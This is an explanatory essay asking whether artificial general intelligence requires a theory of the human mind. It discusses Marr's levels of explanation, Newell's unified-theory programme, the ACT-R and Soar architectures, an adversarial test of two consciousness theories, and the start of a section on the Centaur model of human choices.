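# Theories of the human mind, their gaps, and what they imply for artificial general intelligence

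## What is the argument that AGI needs a theory of the mind?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches the breadth and depth of human cognitive abilities. Some researchers and companies expect it within a few years, and a few people think it already exists. An old objection to both views is that nobody has a theory of how the human mind works, so nobody can build such a system or say when one will arrive. This objection combines several claims that depend on different evidence.

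The phrase "theory of mind" has two meanings. In psychology, it means the ability to attribute mental states, such as purposes and beliefs, to oneself and others. Premack and Woodruff (1978) used it this way when they asked whether a chimpanzee could work out what a human was trying to do. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can directly observe beliefs or intentions, and because attributing them makes it possible to predict behaviour. A child who expects her brother to look for the biscuits where he left them, though she has since moved them, has a theory of mind in this sense. She can do this without knowing anything about how minds work. The ability is also called mindreading, which causes less confusion.

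Philosophers also use "theory of mind" to mean an account of what minds are and how they work. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, uses it this way when he calls functionalism a theory of mind. He describes functionalism as the assumption that a machine which consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Proponents of the objection to early AGI also have the philosophers' sense in mind when they find a theory of the mind missing, since they mean an explanation of how human cognition works.

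Cognition covers perceiving, attending, remembering, learning, reasoning, planning and understanding other people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, divide it into ten faculties and describe what a generally intelligent system should be able to accomplish in each. They deliberately leave open how the system does so, which a theory of the mind would have to explain. Similarly, a horse breeder can time each of her horses to a tenth of a second without knowing what in the heart, the muscle or the stride makes one faster than another.

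### AGI, current methods and scaling

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and serve in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Such systems could be modeled on the brain but did not have to be. Shane Legg, who later co-wrote the DeepMind framework, came up with the same term independently in 2001, when Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he did not love the phrase but came to prefer it to the alternatives, and that he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. According to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the research field from Temple University, the inspiration was psychology's "general intelligence" or g factor, which psychologists infer because people who do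 well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

More definitions have appeared since. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, and gives each system a percentage score for how close it comes. According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On this view, AGI arrived years ago and the objection comes too late. The objection works only against definitions that make human cognition the standard.

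Engineers who build today's leading systems begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. They first train it to predict data. In the case of text, the network takes in a passage and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A training algorithm then changes the parameters slightly, so that the token which in fact came next would have had a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum of

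−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over all positions t in the text, where xₜ is the token at position t. With natural logarithms, a token to which the network had given a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it had given one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Reinforcement learning follows: the model produces answers or actions, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the well-rated kind more likely. The finished systems also spend computing time on intermediate reasoning before they answer. At no stage does anyone have to write down how a person picks a word or solves an equation. The engineers choose the layout of the network, the score and the rule of adjustment, much as a breeder decides that the fastest animals shall have the foals.

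Scaling means improving AI systems by enlarging their ingredients while keeping the method the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists the ingredients as larger models, more data and more computing power, which developers have lately added when systems are used as well as when they are trained. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), which disputes the idea, gives its strong form: whatever makes up general intelligence is already hidden in the statistical patterns of large, varied datasets, and a large enough model will extract it. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power have tended to beat hand-built knowledge, gives the idea some support. Whether scaling is enough is a central disagreement in AGI forecasting, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) splits it into two questions, whether more computing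 power will keep producing gains and whether those gains will add up to general intelligence.

### The premises

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published a well-known version of the objection in their October 2011 article "The Singularity Isn't Near". Ray Kurzweil had forecast that by 2045 machine intelligence would surpass human abilities and set off a runaway change known as the singularity. Allen and Greaves replied that nobody can create the software needed for the singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. In passages reproduced on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, they argue that the search for this understanding meets a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step.

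Without Kurzweil and his date, the argument has this form:

1. An AGI must match human cognition.
2. Nobody can explain central parts of human cognition.
3. What nobody can explain, nobody can build; or, more cautiously, scaling up current methods will not produce it.
4. Therefore forecasts of early AGI have no foundation.

An artificial system can match the human mind in its results or in how it works. Gubrud's definition and the DeepMind framework both concern results, and Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition will likely prove irrelevant to artificial systems. If matching means producing the same results, the premise about matching is nearly true by definition and does not require a theory of the mind. One horse matches another if it runs the mile in the same time, even if their bodies work differently. Someone who insists that AGI must reproduce how human thought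 works can argue more directly that it needs a theory, but is no longer talking about the system Gubrud described.

Both sides of the debate accept that much of human cognition lacks an explanation. Burnell and colleagues, who want to measure progress toward AGI, concede that cognitive science has many unsettled debates and unanswered questions. But explanation comes in degrees. A researcher may be able to describe an ability, predict when it will fail and identify the brain regions involved, yet be unable to explain how it works. The argument succeeds only if the gaps are large and concern abilities that an AGI must have.

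The argument depends mostly on the claim that people can't build what they can't explain. As a general rule, this is false. People bred faster horses for centuries with no genetics and very little physiology. Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that the breeders started with a working horse. Nature had already supplied the heart, lungs and legs, and selection only adjusted them; no number of generations would have produced a horse with wings. The example therefore doesn't refute the more cautious version of the argument, which is about scaling. The remaining question is whether the abilities that today's systems lack can come from improving what those systems already have, as speed did in horses, or require something new, as wings would.

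The conclusion also depends on the premise that the missing theory (or the new method) is not coming soon. Allen and Greaves supplied that premise with their complexity brake. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a reconstruction of their article, Allen considered two routes besides understanding the brain: copying one and creating an equivalent from scratch. He thought copying would be too slow because a scan is of little use without knowing how the parts behave, and he saw no sign that AI research was near an equivalent. AI Impacts objected that the article offered no comparable measure of progress in either field. Slow progress with much left to do does not by itself rule out AGI arriving by a given year.

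The argument still has defenders. In *Creative blocks*, an essay for *Aeon*, the physicist David Deutsch held that what distinguishes human brains cannot be specified in the way that other attributes of computer programs can. He still considers AGI inevitable, though very hard and not imminent, according to the summary of a talk by Deutsch and Siskin in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*. Thomas (2025) likewise calls AGI "theory-limited" in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*. The computer scientist Peter Denning starts from tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot put into words. In a 2026 book, which its publisher announced under the heading *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he writes that how people hold this knowledge is "largely a mystery". Among the argument's opponents, Cannon (2011) replied to Allen in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*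 that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Agüera y Arcas, another opponent, holds that AGI came with the first large language models.

### Building, recognising and forecasting

These premises are used in three different arguments. The building argument is that nobody can engineer an ability that nobody can explain, or that such an ability will not appear through scaling. It applies most naturally when building means writing instructions. Lowney (2026) recounts in *The Rise of the Machine* that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded that computers could never drive cars, because nobody could lay out a driver's skill as the explicit instructions that computers require. Training by prediction and reward does not need such instructions, so a defender of the building argument today has to explain why training will also fail to produce the ability.

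The recognition argument claims that without a theory of the mind, nobody can tell whether a machine has general intelligence or how close it has come. It leaves open what engineers can produce. Someone has to compare the machine with a human being, and a correct answer on a test does not show how the machine reached it. A breeder who wants fast horses can simply time them with a stopwatch. But if a buyer wants a horse that will stay sound on any ground, wins on one dry track are weak evidence, and a buyer who does not know what keeps a leg sound will have trouble saying which further trials would settle the question. General intelligence looks more like soundness than speed because it is a matter of breadth.

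Such disputes have already begun. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, but a percentage assumes an agreed scale. When a commentary in *Nature* declared that large language models already have enough breadth and depth to count as AGI, Salvaggio objected that engineers design these models to produce the outward signs of thought, so using the same tests to build and judge them is circular. If he is right, success on those tests does not prove general ability.

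The forecasting argument is that forecasts of early AGI are unfounded because some abilities remain unexplained. It can draw on the building argument but does not have to. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names six problems for basic research, including continual learning (acquiring lasting knowledge during use without losing earlier knowledge) and data efficiency (how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience). On this view, AGI is as far away as the time it takes to solve them, which nobody can predict well. The difficulty for this argument is that a trend can support a forecast without an explanation. With fifty years of race times, the breeder can draw a line through them and make a decent guess about next season without any physiology. But the line can't show her how fast horses can ever become, because that limit depends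 on hearts and tendons, about which it contains no direct information.

Each argument can fail while another holds. If a laboratory trained a system with every human ability and nobody could explain how it worked, the building argument would be refuted, but the recognition argument would matter more, since people would have to decide what the laboratory had made. A perfect test of general intelligence would answer the recognition argument but would not show engineers how to build a system that passes. And someone who is sure that engineers can build a mind without understanding it may still distrust every published date for AGI, because no theory predicts how much more training, or what change of method, the job will take.

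The building and forecasting arguments even conflict. Someone who believes that AGI must wait for a theory, and that the theory is decades away, is making a confident forecast. But if missing knowledge makes the timing unpredictable, as the forecasting argument holds, there is no basis for calling AGI either distant or close. The common claim that AGI cannot be near because nobody understands the mind therefore depends on the building argument, plus some reason to think that understanding will come slowly.

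## What would a theory of the mind have to explain?

You could correctly explain how a shop's till works by saying that it adds up prices, that it adds them digit by digit with a carry, or that it has certain circuits inside. David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, separated explanations of the mind in the same way, into three levels. The computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical machinery. According to *In memorial of David C.Marr*, a tribute page, Marr and Tomaso Poggio introduced the levels to oppose the view that understanding the neurons would be enough. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gave an earlier version with four levels,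 including a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

### One sum at three levels

The sum 47 + 38 can be worked out on paper, on an abacus or in a chip. At the computational level, all three methods are the same, because each turns two numbers into their sum. The reason for adding depends on what the result is used for. A shopkeeper wants the bill to be the same whatever order she enters the goods in, and she wants a free item to leave it unchanged. Adding the prices meets both requirements, while multiplying them meets only the first, because one free item would make the whole bill zero.

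There are different procedures for adding 47 and 38. On paper, most people start from the right. They add 7 and 8 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which gives 85. An abacus user usually starts from the left. She has 4 on the tens rod and 7 on the ones rod, and she adds 3 tens. The ones rod has no room for 8 more, so she takes 2 away and adds another ten, which leaves 8 tens and 5 ones. A simple adding circuit works in binary, where 47 is 101111 and 38 is 100110. At each position it takes in two digits and a carry. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two of them are. The result is 1010101, which is 85.

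The implementation level describes the physical things that do the addition. These could be a pencil, a hand and a brain that remembers that 7 + 8 is 15, or beads on rods, or transistors that switch between two voltages.

An observer who saw only the answers could still learn about the procedure from the mistakes. Someone who forgets the carry on paper gets 75, which is ten too few. An abacus user who forgets to take away the 2 gets 87. A chip that stores only eight binary digits gives 200 + 100 as 44, because it drops 256 from the total. Psychologists use errors and reaction times in the same way. Marr (1982) describes an experiment in which people had to decide whether two pictured objects differed only by a rotation or by a reflection as well. Their decision time rose linearly with the angle between the objects, as if they were turning one of them in their heads. Marr called this interpretation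 controversial, but he valued the experiment for making psychologists take seriously the question of how the mind represents an object.

Marr also had an example from vision. In Marr (1982), in *Vision*, he set side by side a formula, a piece of retina and a silicon chip built by Graham Nudd of Hughes Research Laboratories. The formula is

∇²G * I

where I is the image, G is a bell-shaped filter that blurs it slightly, * is the operation of applying a filter across the image, and ∇² responds to abrupt changes in brightness, such as those at the edge of an object. The chip computed this, and Marr believed that the retina does roughly the same, at least in part. He did not think the levels were fully independent. The computational theory depends only on the task, but the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware too. Starting from the left suits beads, which a finger can move again, and suits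 ink badly, because a late carry means crossing out a digit.

An ability can be understood at one level but not another, so a claim that nobody understands it should specify the level. Someone could trace every wire in a calculator without noticing that it adds. For the mind, the computational level is often the hardest to state. Addition has an exact definition, but nobody has one for understanding a story or having good judgement, so it is unclear exactly what an algorithm for either would have to do.

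### Newell's complaint

Marr's levels apply to one ability at a time. Allen Newell, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology, worried that explanations of separate abilities would never add up to a theory of the whole mind. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972) comments on a set of papers by some of his favourite experimenters. He thought the papers were excellent, but he could not see how even work this good would lead to a science of the mind. He listed 59 effects that psychologists were studying, from the moon illusion to people's tendency to remember the end of a list best. He also listed 24 either-or questions that they used to explain them, such as nature or nurture, serial or parallel processing, and one memory store or two. He expected another thirty years of this work to add perhaps a hundred effects and forty questions.

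One of Newell's cases concerned people who hear a different series of items in each ear at the same time. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items pair by pair. The first explanation was that switching between ears takes time. Eighteen years and hundreds of papers later, an article in *Science* proposed that the results depend only on how long each item has to be held in memory. Newell was confident that this would not settle the matter either.

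He attributed much of the trouble to people's freedom to do the same task by different methods, as with the sum above. An average over two people who use different methods may describe neither of them. Suppose ten people each learn a word in a single jump, the first on trial one, the second on trial two and so on. Their average score rises by ten percentage points a trial, and a psychologist who sees only the average will conclude that learning is gradual.

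Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could write models complete enough to carry out the experimental task. They could take one complex task, such as chess, and explain all of it, designing every experiment to fit the others. Donald Dansereau had done something similar for mental multiplication problems such as 17 × 638. He measured the time for each elementary step in separate small studies and put the values into a model of the whole calculation. Or psychologists could build a single program that performs many tasks, such as all the parts of a standard intelligence test.

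Newell did not feel the same distress about AI, his other field. He wrote that new AI programs kept doing everything their predecessors had done and more. This observation is awkward for the building argument because Newell, one of the people best placed to compare the two fields, saw progress accumulate in engineering while it did not in psychology. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the programs he had in mind were narrow, and a series of better narrow programs need not lead to a general one.

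### One set of mechanisms

By 1990 Newell had turned his third remedy into a demand for a unified theory of cognition, in which one set of mechanisms accounts for all of it. His own attempt was a program called Soar. In 1980 and again in 1990, he also listed about a dozen conditions that the mechanisms would have to satisfy.

Newell put flexibility first. People learn to control air traffic and program computers, though evolution did not prepare them for either, and he took this to mean that the mind can carry out almost any computation, apart from its slips and limited memory. It must do so at human speed, so a procedure that finds words too slowly for conversation cannot explain how people talk. The mind must also act in ways that serve its needs, draw on vast knowledge, cope with errors and surprises, use symbols and abstractions, use language, learn from experience and have a sense of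 self. Finally, a child must be able to develop these abilities, evolution must have been able to produce them, and a brain must be able to implement them.

The list can rule out theories that fit laboratory results. Newell complained that psychologists proposed strict limits on short-term memory without asking whether a person with such a memory could function intelligently. A theory might predict exactly which words people forget in a memory experiment and still imply that nobody could follow a newspaper article.

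In 2003 two psychologists turned the list into a graded test of theories. *Poppering the Newell Test* (2004) objected that the test gives credit for the areas a theory covers but does too little to exclude theories that make false predictions. That seems right, since a vague theory can cover many areas by making few specific claims. A system could even satisfy the whole list and still work quite differently from a human mind, so a theory of the human mind also has to match the details of human performance, including the mistakes.

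An AGI has fewer requirements to meet than a theory of the human mind. To match what people can do, it needs flexibility, speed, knowledge and learning, but it does not have to arise by evolution, grow up or run on neurons.

### The abilities themselves

Newell's conditions apply to the mechanisms as a whole. A theory would also have to explain each of the main abilities, which overlap with the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's framework:

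- Perception: how a person gets from the light on her retinas to a cup half hidden behind a kettle, when many other arrangements of objects would produce the same image.
- Memory: how she finds one fact among a lifetime's worth in under a second, and why she loses others.
- Learning: how experience changes what she can do without spoiling what she could do before.
- Language: how she understands a sentence that she has never heard and has a reply ready almost as soon as it ends.
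- Reasoning: how she draws conclusions from what she knows, and how she picks which of the things she knows to use.
- Planning: how she breaks a distant aim, such as a degree, into steps, and what she does when a step fails.
- Self-monitoring: how she can tell that a name is on the tip of her tongue, or that she has misread a question.
- Social understanding: how she works out from people's behaviour what they want and believe, which is mindreading.
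- Motivation: why she does one thing and not another, and where new goals come from.

These abilities also have to work together. A driver hears an ambulance while she is talking. She breaks off, looks in the mirror, guesses on which side the ambulance will pass, pulls over, and then finishes her sentence. Even correct theories of hearing, speech, memory and mindreading might not explain what made her stop talking and what made her resume. Newell called the missing part the control structure, which determines which operation happens when. He thought Atkinson and Shiffrin's well-known model of human memory lacked one, so they had to devise a separate model for each task.

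Newborns can't plan or talk, but within a few years they do both. A theory of the mind also has to specify what children start with and how they develop adult abilities from there. A model that fits adult reasoning well is still wrong as an account of people if no infant could develop the reasoning it describes.

### Names and explanations

A name for a result is easily mistaken for an explanation, but an explanation should predict something that a description of the result does not. If a man can repeat seven digits but not twelve, saying that his short-term memory has a limited capacity only describes the result again. That description is consistent with at least two explanations, which make different predictions. If memories fade with time, he should lose digits during a silent pause. If new items interfere with old ones, a silent pause should do little harm, but hearing other digits should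 do a lot.

Newell made a similar point about programming languages, where "just having names for the operations is not enough". Someone who knows that a program can add, take square roots and store values does not know what it does, because that depends on the order of the operations and the conditions for each. He applied the same standard to his colleagues Bill Chase and Herbert Simon's work on how chess masters perceive and remember positions. Newell accepted that they had a theory of the masters' memory for patterns, but it did not yet explain why masters play better. To explain that, someone would have to link each pattern to a move, write the program and see whether it played well.

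### Consciousness

The sense of self that Newell included leads to the most disputed item, consciousness, which raises two questions. When a child touches a hot stove, she pulls her hand away, remembers the stove, avoids it afterwards and tells her father where it hurts. The first question is what consciousness does, which here means how information about the burn comes to affect her movement, memory, later behavior and speech. The second is why the burn also feels like something, when it seems that all the same effects could have happened in a creature that felt nothing. Philosophers call this second question the hard problem.

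Theories of consciousness address different questions. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it widely, so that many processes can use it. Its proponents call the sudden amplification "ignition" and give the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, a central part in it. *Illuminating consciousness* describes the theory as mainly explaining how information becomes available for report, and as less directly concerned with why that should feel like anything. Integrated information theory addresses this second question, known as the hard problem. It identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, in a way that no division into parts can account for, and measures this power by a quantity called phi. Its proponents expect the highest phi in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex.

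In PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, Tim Bayne recalls that he and Anil Seth listed 22 biological theories of consciousness in 2022, and that Robert Kuhn, with looser criteria, counted more than 200 in 2024. Researchers have mostly tested these theories separately, with methods they chose themselves.

### The adversarial test

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested the two theories against each other. Proponents of both theories agreed in advance on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as a failure. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

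The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each clearly visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and seen from the front, the left or the right. They had to spot a few particular targets, so only some kinds of image were relevant to the task in any block of trials, which helped to separate seeing an image from doing something with it. The team scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and shows precisely where brain activity occurs, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows precisely when it occurs. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. For the two scanning methods, the team tuned its analysis on a third of the usable data and reported results from the rest, 73 people for MRI and 65 for MEG.

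There were three predictions for each theory.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where in the brain is the content of what people see? | Predicted: most clearly at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex. Found: yes. | Predicted: in the prefrontal cortex too. Found: yes for face versus object; no for which individual face or object; for direction of view, at most a faint trace. |
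| What happens while the image stays in view? | Predicted: activity at the back lasts as long as the image. Found: yes for category, though in few electrodes; not for direction of view. | Predicted: a burst in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and another when it goes. Found: only the first. |
| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted: areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts. Found: only brief synchrony. | Predicted: a brief link between the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects. Found: not on the agreed measure; yes on a second, exploratory one. |

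Using signals from electrodes at the back of the brain, a program could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a person was seeing a face or an object. With prefrontal electrodes, its accuracy was about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Prefrontal MEG signals gave 35% accuracy for the direction of a face, compared with 33% for guessing, and even that small difference may have come from signals from other brain areas.

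Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing second burst the most serious result for workspace theory. People's experience changes when the image disappears, so the workspace should respond again. Yet none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted two bursts. Many responded strongly when the image appeared, so weak instruments probably don't explain the absence. The most serious result for integrated information theory is the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, because in that theory, consciousness depends on how the parts of a network affect one another. Limited measurement could more easily explain this result, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas concerned.

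Proponents of integrated information theory stressed that results from the back of the brain fit the first two predictions well. A reply from the global neuronal workspace side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, pointed to the burst at the start, which came when the theory predicted and did not depend on how long the image lasted. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and argues that the more important lesson concerns what researchers can measure.

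The experiment could not test either theory's core claims. It tested where in the brain proponents expect the mechanism to be, and they can revise the location and keep the theory. This matters most for integrated information theory, which more than 100 academics have called pseudoscience. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, Klincewicz, Cheng and others (2025) argue that its core claims are untestable even in principle, and testing the mechanism's location does not answer that objection. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examine the pseudoscience charge critically and want the field to learn from the dispute.

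Participants also saw every image clearly, so the experiment did not compare seeing with failing to see. *Two stages of processing for visual awareness identified* (Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract by several members of the same team, makes that comparison using a video game whose players overlook things in plain view. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out tests of both theories in monkeys and mice. The neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Chalmers won, according to *Inside the big bet on consciousness* in Nautilus.

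### Does an AGI have to be conscious?

One reason to think so is that AGI is supposed to match human cognition, and being conscious seems to be a large part of having a human mind. Consciousness may also be useful. If workspace theory is roughly right, it lets the driver's hearing, speech, memory and steering all respond to the same siren. A machine without something that does the same job would probably be worse than a person at handling unexpected events.

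But the practical reason supports requiring a theory to explain only what consciousness does. The usual definitions of AGI concern what a system can accomplish, so a feeling that had no effect on performance would not count towards any of them. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, so two machines could give the same answers to every question even if only one of them were conscious. Newell kept self-awareness on his list, though he admitted that its function was not evident.

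There is little reason to add consciousness to the definition of AGI as a separate requirement, whether or not feeling affects what people can do. It may do so. Pain, for instance, may move people in a way that mere information about damage would not. If so, a machine without feeling should fall short in some ability, and a good enough test of its abilities would reveal the shortfall without mentioning consciousness. If feeling makes no such difference, a machine can be an AGI without it. The hard problem by itself therefore gives little support to the claim that AGI must be far off. Ignorance of what consciousness does is a better reason to doubt that AGI is near, because engineers might leave out a mechanism that general intelligence needs.

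## How much do existing theories of the mind and brain explain?

Existing theories explain parts of the mind, but most cover only one ability or one level of description, and those that aim at the whole mind need a lot of help from the researcher. The longest-running attempts at the whole are cognitive architectures, programs that specify the mind's fixed parts and how they interact. Two examples are Newell's Soar and ACT-R, which John Anderson and Christian Lebiere developed at Carnegie Mellon University to model human behaviour. More than 700 publications have used ACT-R, on subjects that range from memory for word lists to algebra and driving.

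### One step of thought in ACT-R

ACT-R has two long-term memories. One holds facts, in small records called chunks with labelled slots. The other holds rules, each with conditions and actions. The rules can read and change only a few buffers, each of which holds a single chunk, and the buffers connect the rules to the fact memory, the eyes and the hands. With the parts that Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes, the ones column of 47 + 38 would go roughly like this:

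1. The goal buffer holds a chunk for the column, with 7 and 8 in two slots and nothing yet in the slot for the answer.
2. The program compares the conditions of its rules with the buffers. Suppose that two rules match, one for recalling the sum and one for counting up from 7.
3. It picks one of them, partly by utility, a number that past rewards have raised or lowered. Suppose that recall wins.
4. The rule fires and sends the fact memory a cue, which asks for an addition fact containing 7 and 8.
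5. The fact memory looks for the chunk that best fits the cue. Activation, a measure of how available each chunk is, also affects the result, and so does some random noise. Only one search can run at a time.
6. The chunk for 7 + 8 = 15 arrives in the retrieval buffer. Now a different rule matches, which writes 5 and notes the carry, and the cycle starts again.

Choosing and applying one rule takes about 50 milliseconds of simulated human time. The search takes longer or shorter depending on the chunk's activation, whose main part, base-level activation, depends on how often and how recently the person has used the fact:

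B = ln(Σ tⱼ^−d)

Here tⱼ is the time since the j-th use, and d is the rate of decay, which modellers usually leave at 0.5. If someone used the fact 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, the two terms are 0.5 and 0.1, so B = ln 0.6, or about −0.51. A minute later, the uses were 64 and 160 seconds ago, the terms add up to about 0.20, and B has fallen to about −1.59. Other things being equal, ACT-R's retrieval time is proportional to e^−B, so the fact now takes about three times as long to recall. If activation falls far enough, recall fails. Practice can make up for delay. Ten uses, all 100 seconds ago, give B = ln 1 = 0, higher than either earlier value.

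A psychologist can use the formula to predict, from a record of what someone practised and when, which facts the person will recall slowly and which they will probably forget. These predictions can be tested and may turn out wrong. Anderson explained the formula's shape by arguing that memory is adapted to its surroundings, where something that people have needed often and recently is likely to be needed again.

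ACT-R also has an account of how skill develops with practice. When two rules fire one after the other, it can merge them and drop the memory search between them. The merged rule for this column would write 5 and carry 1 as soon as 7 and 8 appeared. The new rule starts with a low utility, which rises each time ACT-R creates the same rule again, and after enough repetitions it replaces the original pair. In this account, a beginner has to recall the sum but learns with practice to write the digit directly.

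### Soar and the Common Model

Soar has much the same layout as ACT-R, but its developers mainly want to build capable artificial agents, which explains the differences. Soar's working memory has no size limit, while ACT-R's is limited to its buffers. According to Laird, who leads Soar's development, this makes complex agents easier to build in Soar but less likely to reproduce how people manage a few items in mind. Soar also has a separate memory for past episodes, which stores snapshots of everything in its main working memory.

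Soar's most distinctive feature is how it handles getting stuck. If a Soar program could start a sum from either end and has no reason to prefer one, it treats the choice as a subproblem and works on it with the same machinery it uses for everything else. Once it has an answer, it stores a new rule so that it won't get stuck there again. Soar can learn such a rule from a single case. People learn more slowly, and researchers who wanted Soar to match human skill learning closely had to modify it so that it learned each rule several times before using it.

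In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom combined the features that ACT-R and Soar share into the Common Model of Cognition. It has perception, movement, working memory, a memory for facts, a memory for procedures, and a cycle that selects one action at a time. It has no separate parts for planning, language or thinking about one's own thinking, which must all come from long sequences of cycles. If this bold claim is right, it would answer Newell's complaint that psychologists' separate explanations never combine into one theory. The three acknowledge gaps, however. Both programs lack a mechanism for judging long stretches of time, and Laird can only suggest how they might produce the feeling that a name is on the tip of the tongue.

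The larger gap is that these programs depend on what the researcher supplies. For column addition, someone has to write the starting rules, enter the addition facts and decide what slots a column should have. Harder tasks may need extra parts, such as the special buffers that some ACT-R language programs use for intermediate results. Rewards often come from hand-written rules too, and Laird notes that a new task may then need new rules. The programs learn mostly by speeding up and tuning procedures that someone gave them. They explain well how a person who can already add gets faster at it, but they explain much less about how a child who hears that 47 sheep have joined 38 others realises that this calls for addition. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that theories of this kind could ever explain such judgements of relevance.

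Soar is also the closest thing to a test of whether general intelligence can be built from a theory of the mind. It has not produced an AGI so far, and the most capable general systems came from training large neural networks instead. This is only weak evidence against the claim that engineers need a theory first, because a better theory might have done better.

### Bayesian and predictive theories

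Bayesian theories start from the problem a person faces and treat perception and thought as the best use of uncertain evidence. A person's new beliefs depend on her earlier beliefs and on how well each possibility fits the evidence. Suppose that a woman judges a ridge to be 55 millimetres high by sight, with a typical error of 1 millimetre, and 58 by touch, with a typical error of 2. The best estimate weights each judgement by the inverse square of its error, 1 and 1/4, which gives 55.6. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks measured the reliability of people's sight and touch separately, predicted how people would combine them, and found that the predictions were nearly right. But Bayesian modellers do not always fix their quantities in advance like this. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that a modeller can adjust the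 prior beliefs, the treatment of evidence or the penalties for error until almost any behaviour appears optimal. The theories also mostly leave open how the brain reaches its answers. Thirty yes-or-no questions have about a billion combinations of answers, and the brain can hardly weigh each of them.

According to predictive-processing theories, higher areas of the brain predict the signals that lower areas should be receiving and send those predictions down. The lower areas send back only the error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual signals, and the higher areas revise their predictions to reduce it. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a network on this plan in 1999 and trained it on photographs of natural scenes. Some of its units responded to a short bar but barely to a longer one, as some cells in the visual cortex do. Rao and Ballard explained that long edges are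 common in natural scenes, so the network predicts the longer bar, leaving little error to send up. Broader versions of the theory hold that animals also act to make their predictions come true. Critics asked why such an animal would not walk into a dark room and stay there, since nothing in it would be surprising. Proponents replied that an animal predicts food, movement and company, and so finds the dark room surprising. This may be correct, but if theorists can add whatever predictions the behaviour requires, they are assuming the behaviour rather than explaining it. The proposal about the visual cortex is far easier to test than a theory meant to explain all of an animal's behaviour.

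### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on what people had done in psychology experiments instead of designing mechanisms. Their dataset, Psych-101, describes 160 experiments in words and covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript follows one person through a whole session, with the instructions, what she saw, what she chose and what happened next. Many of the experiments concern learning and decisions, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts.

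The team built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged, added 0.15% as many new ones, and trained the new ones for about five days on a single processor. They scored the model's predictions only on the tokens that recorded a person's choice, so it was trained to predict what people would do and not how experimenters write instructions.

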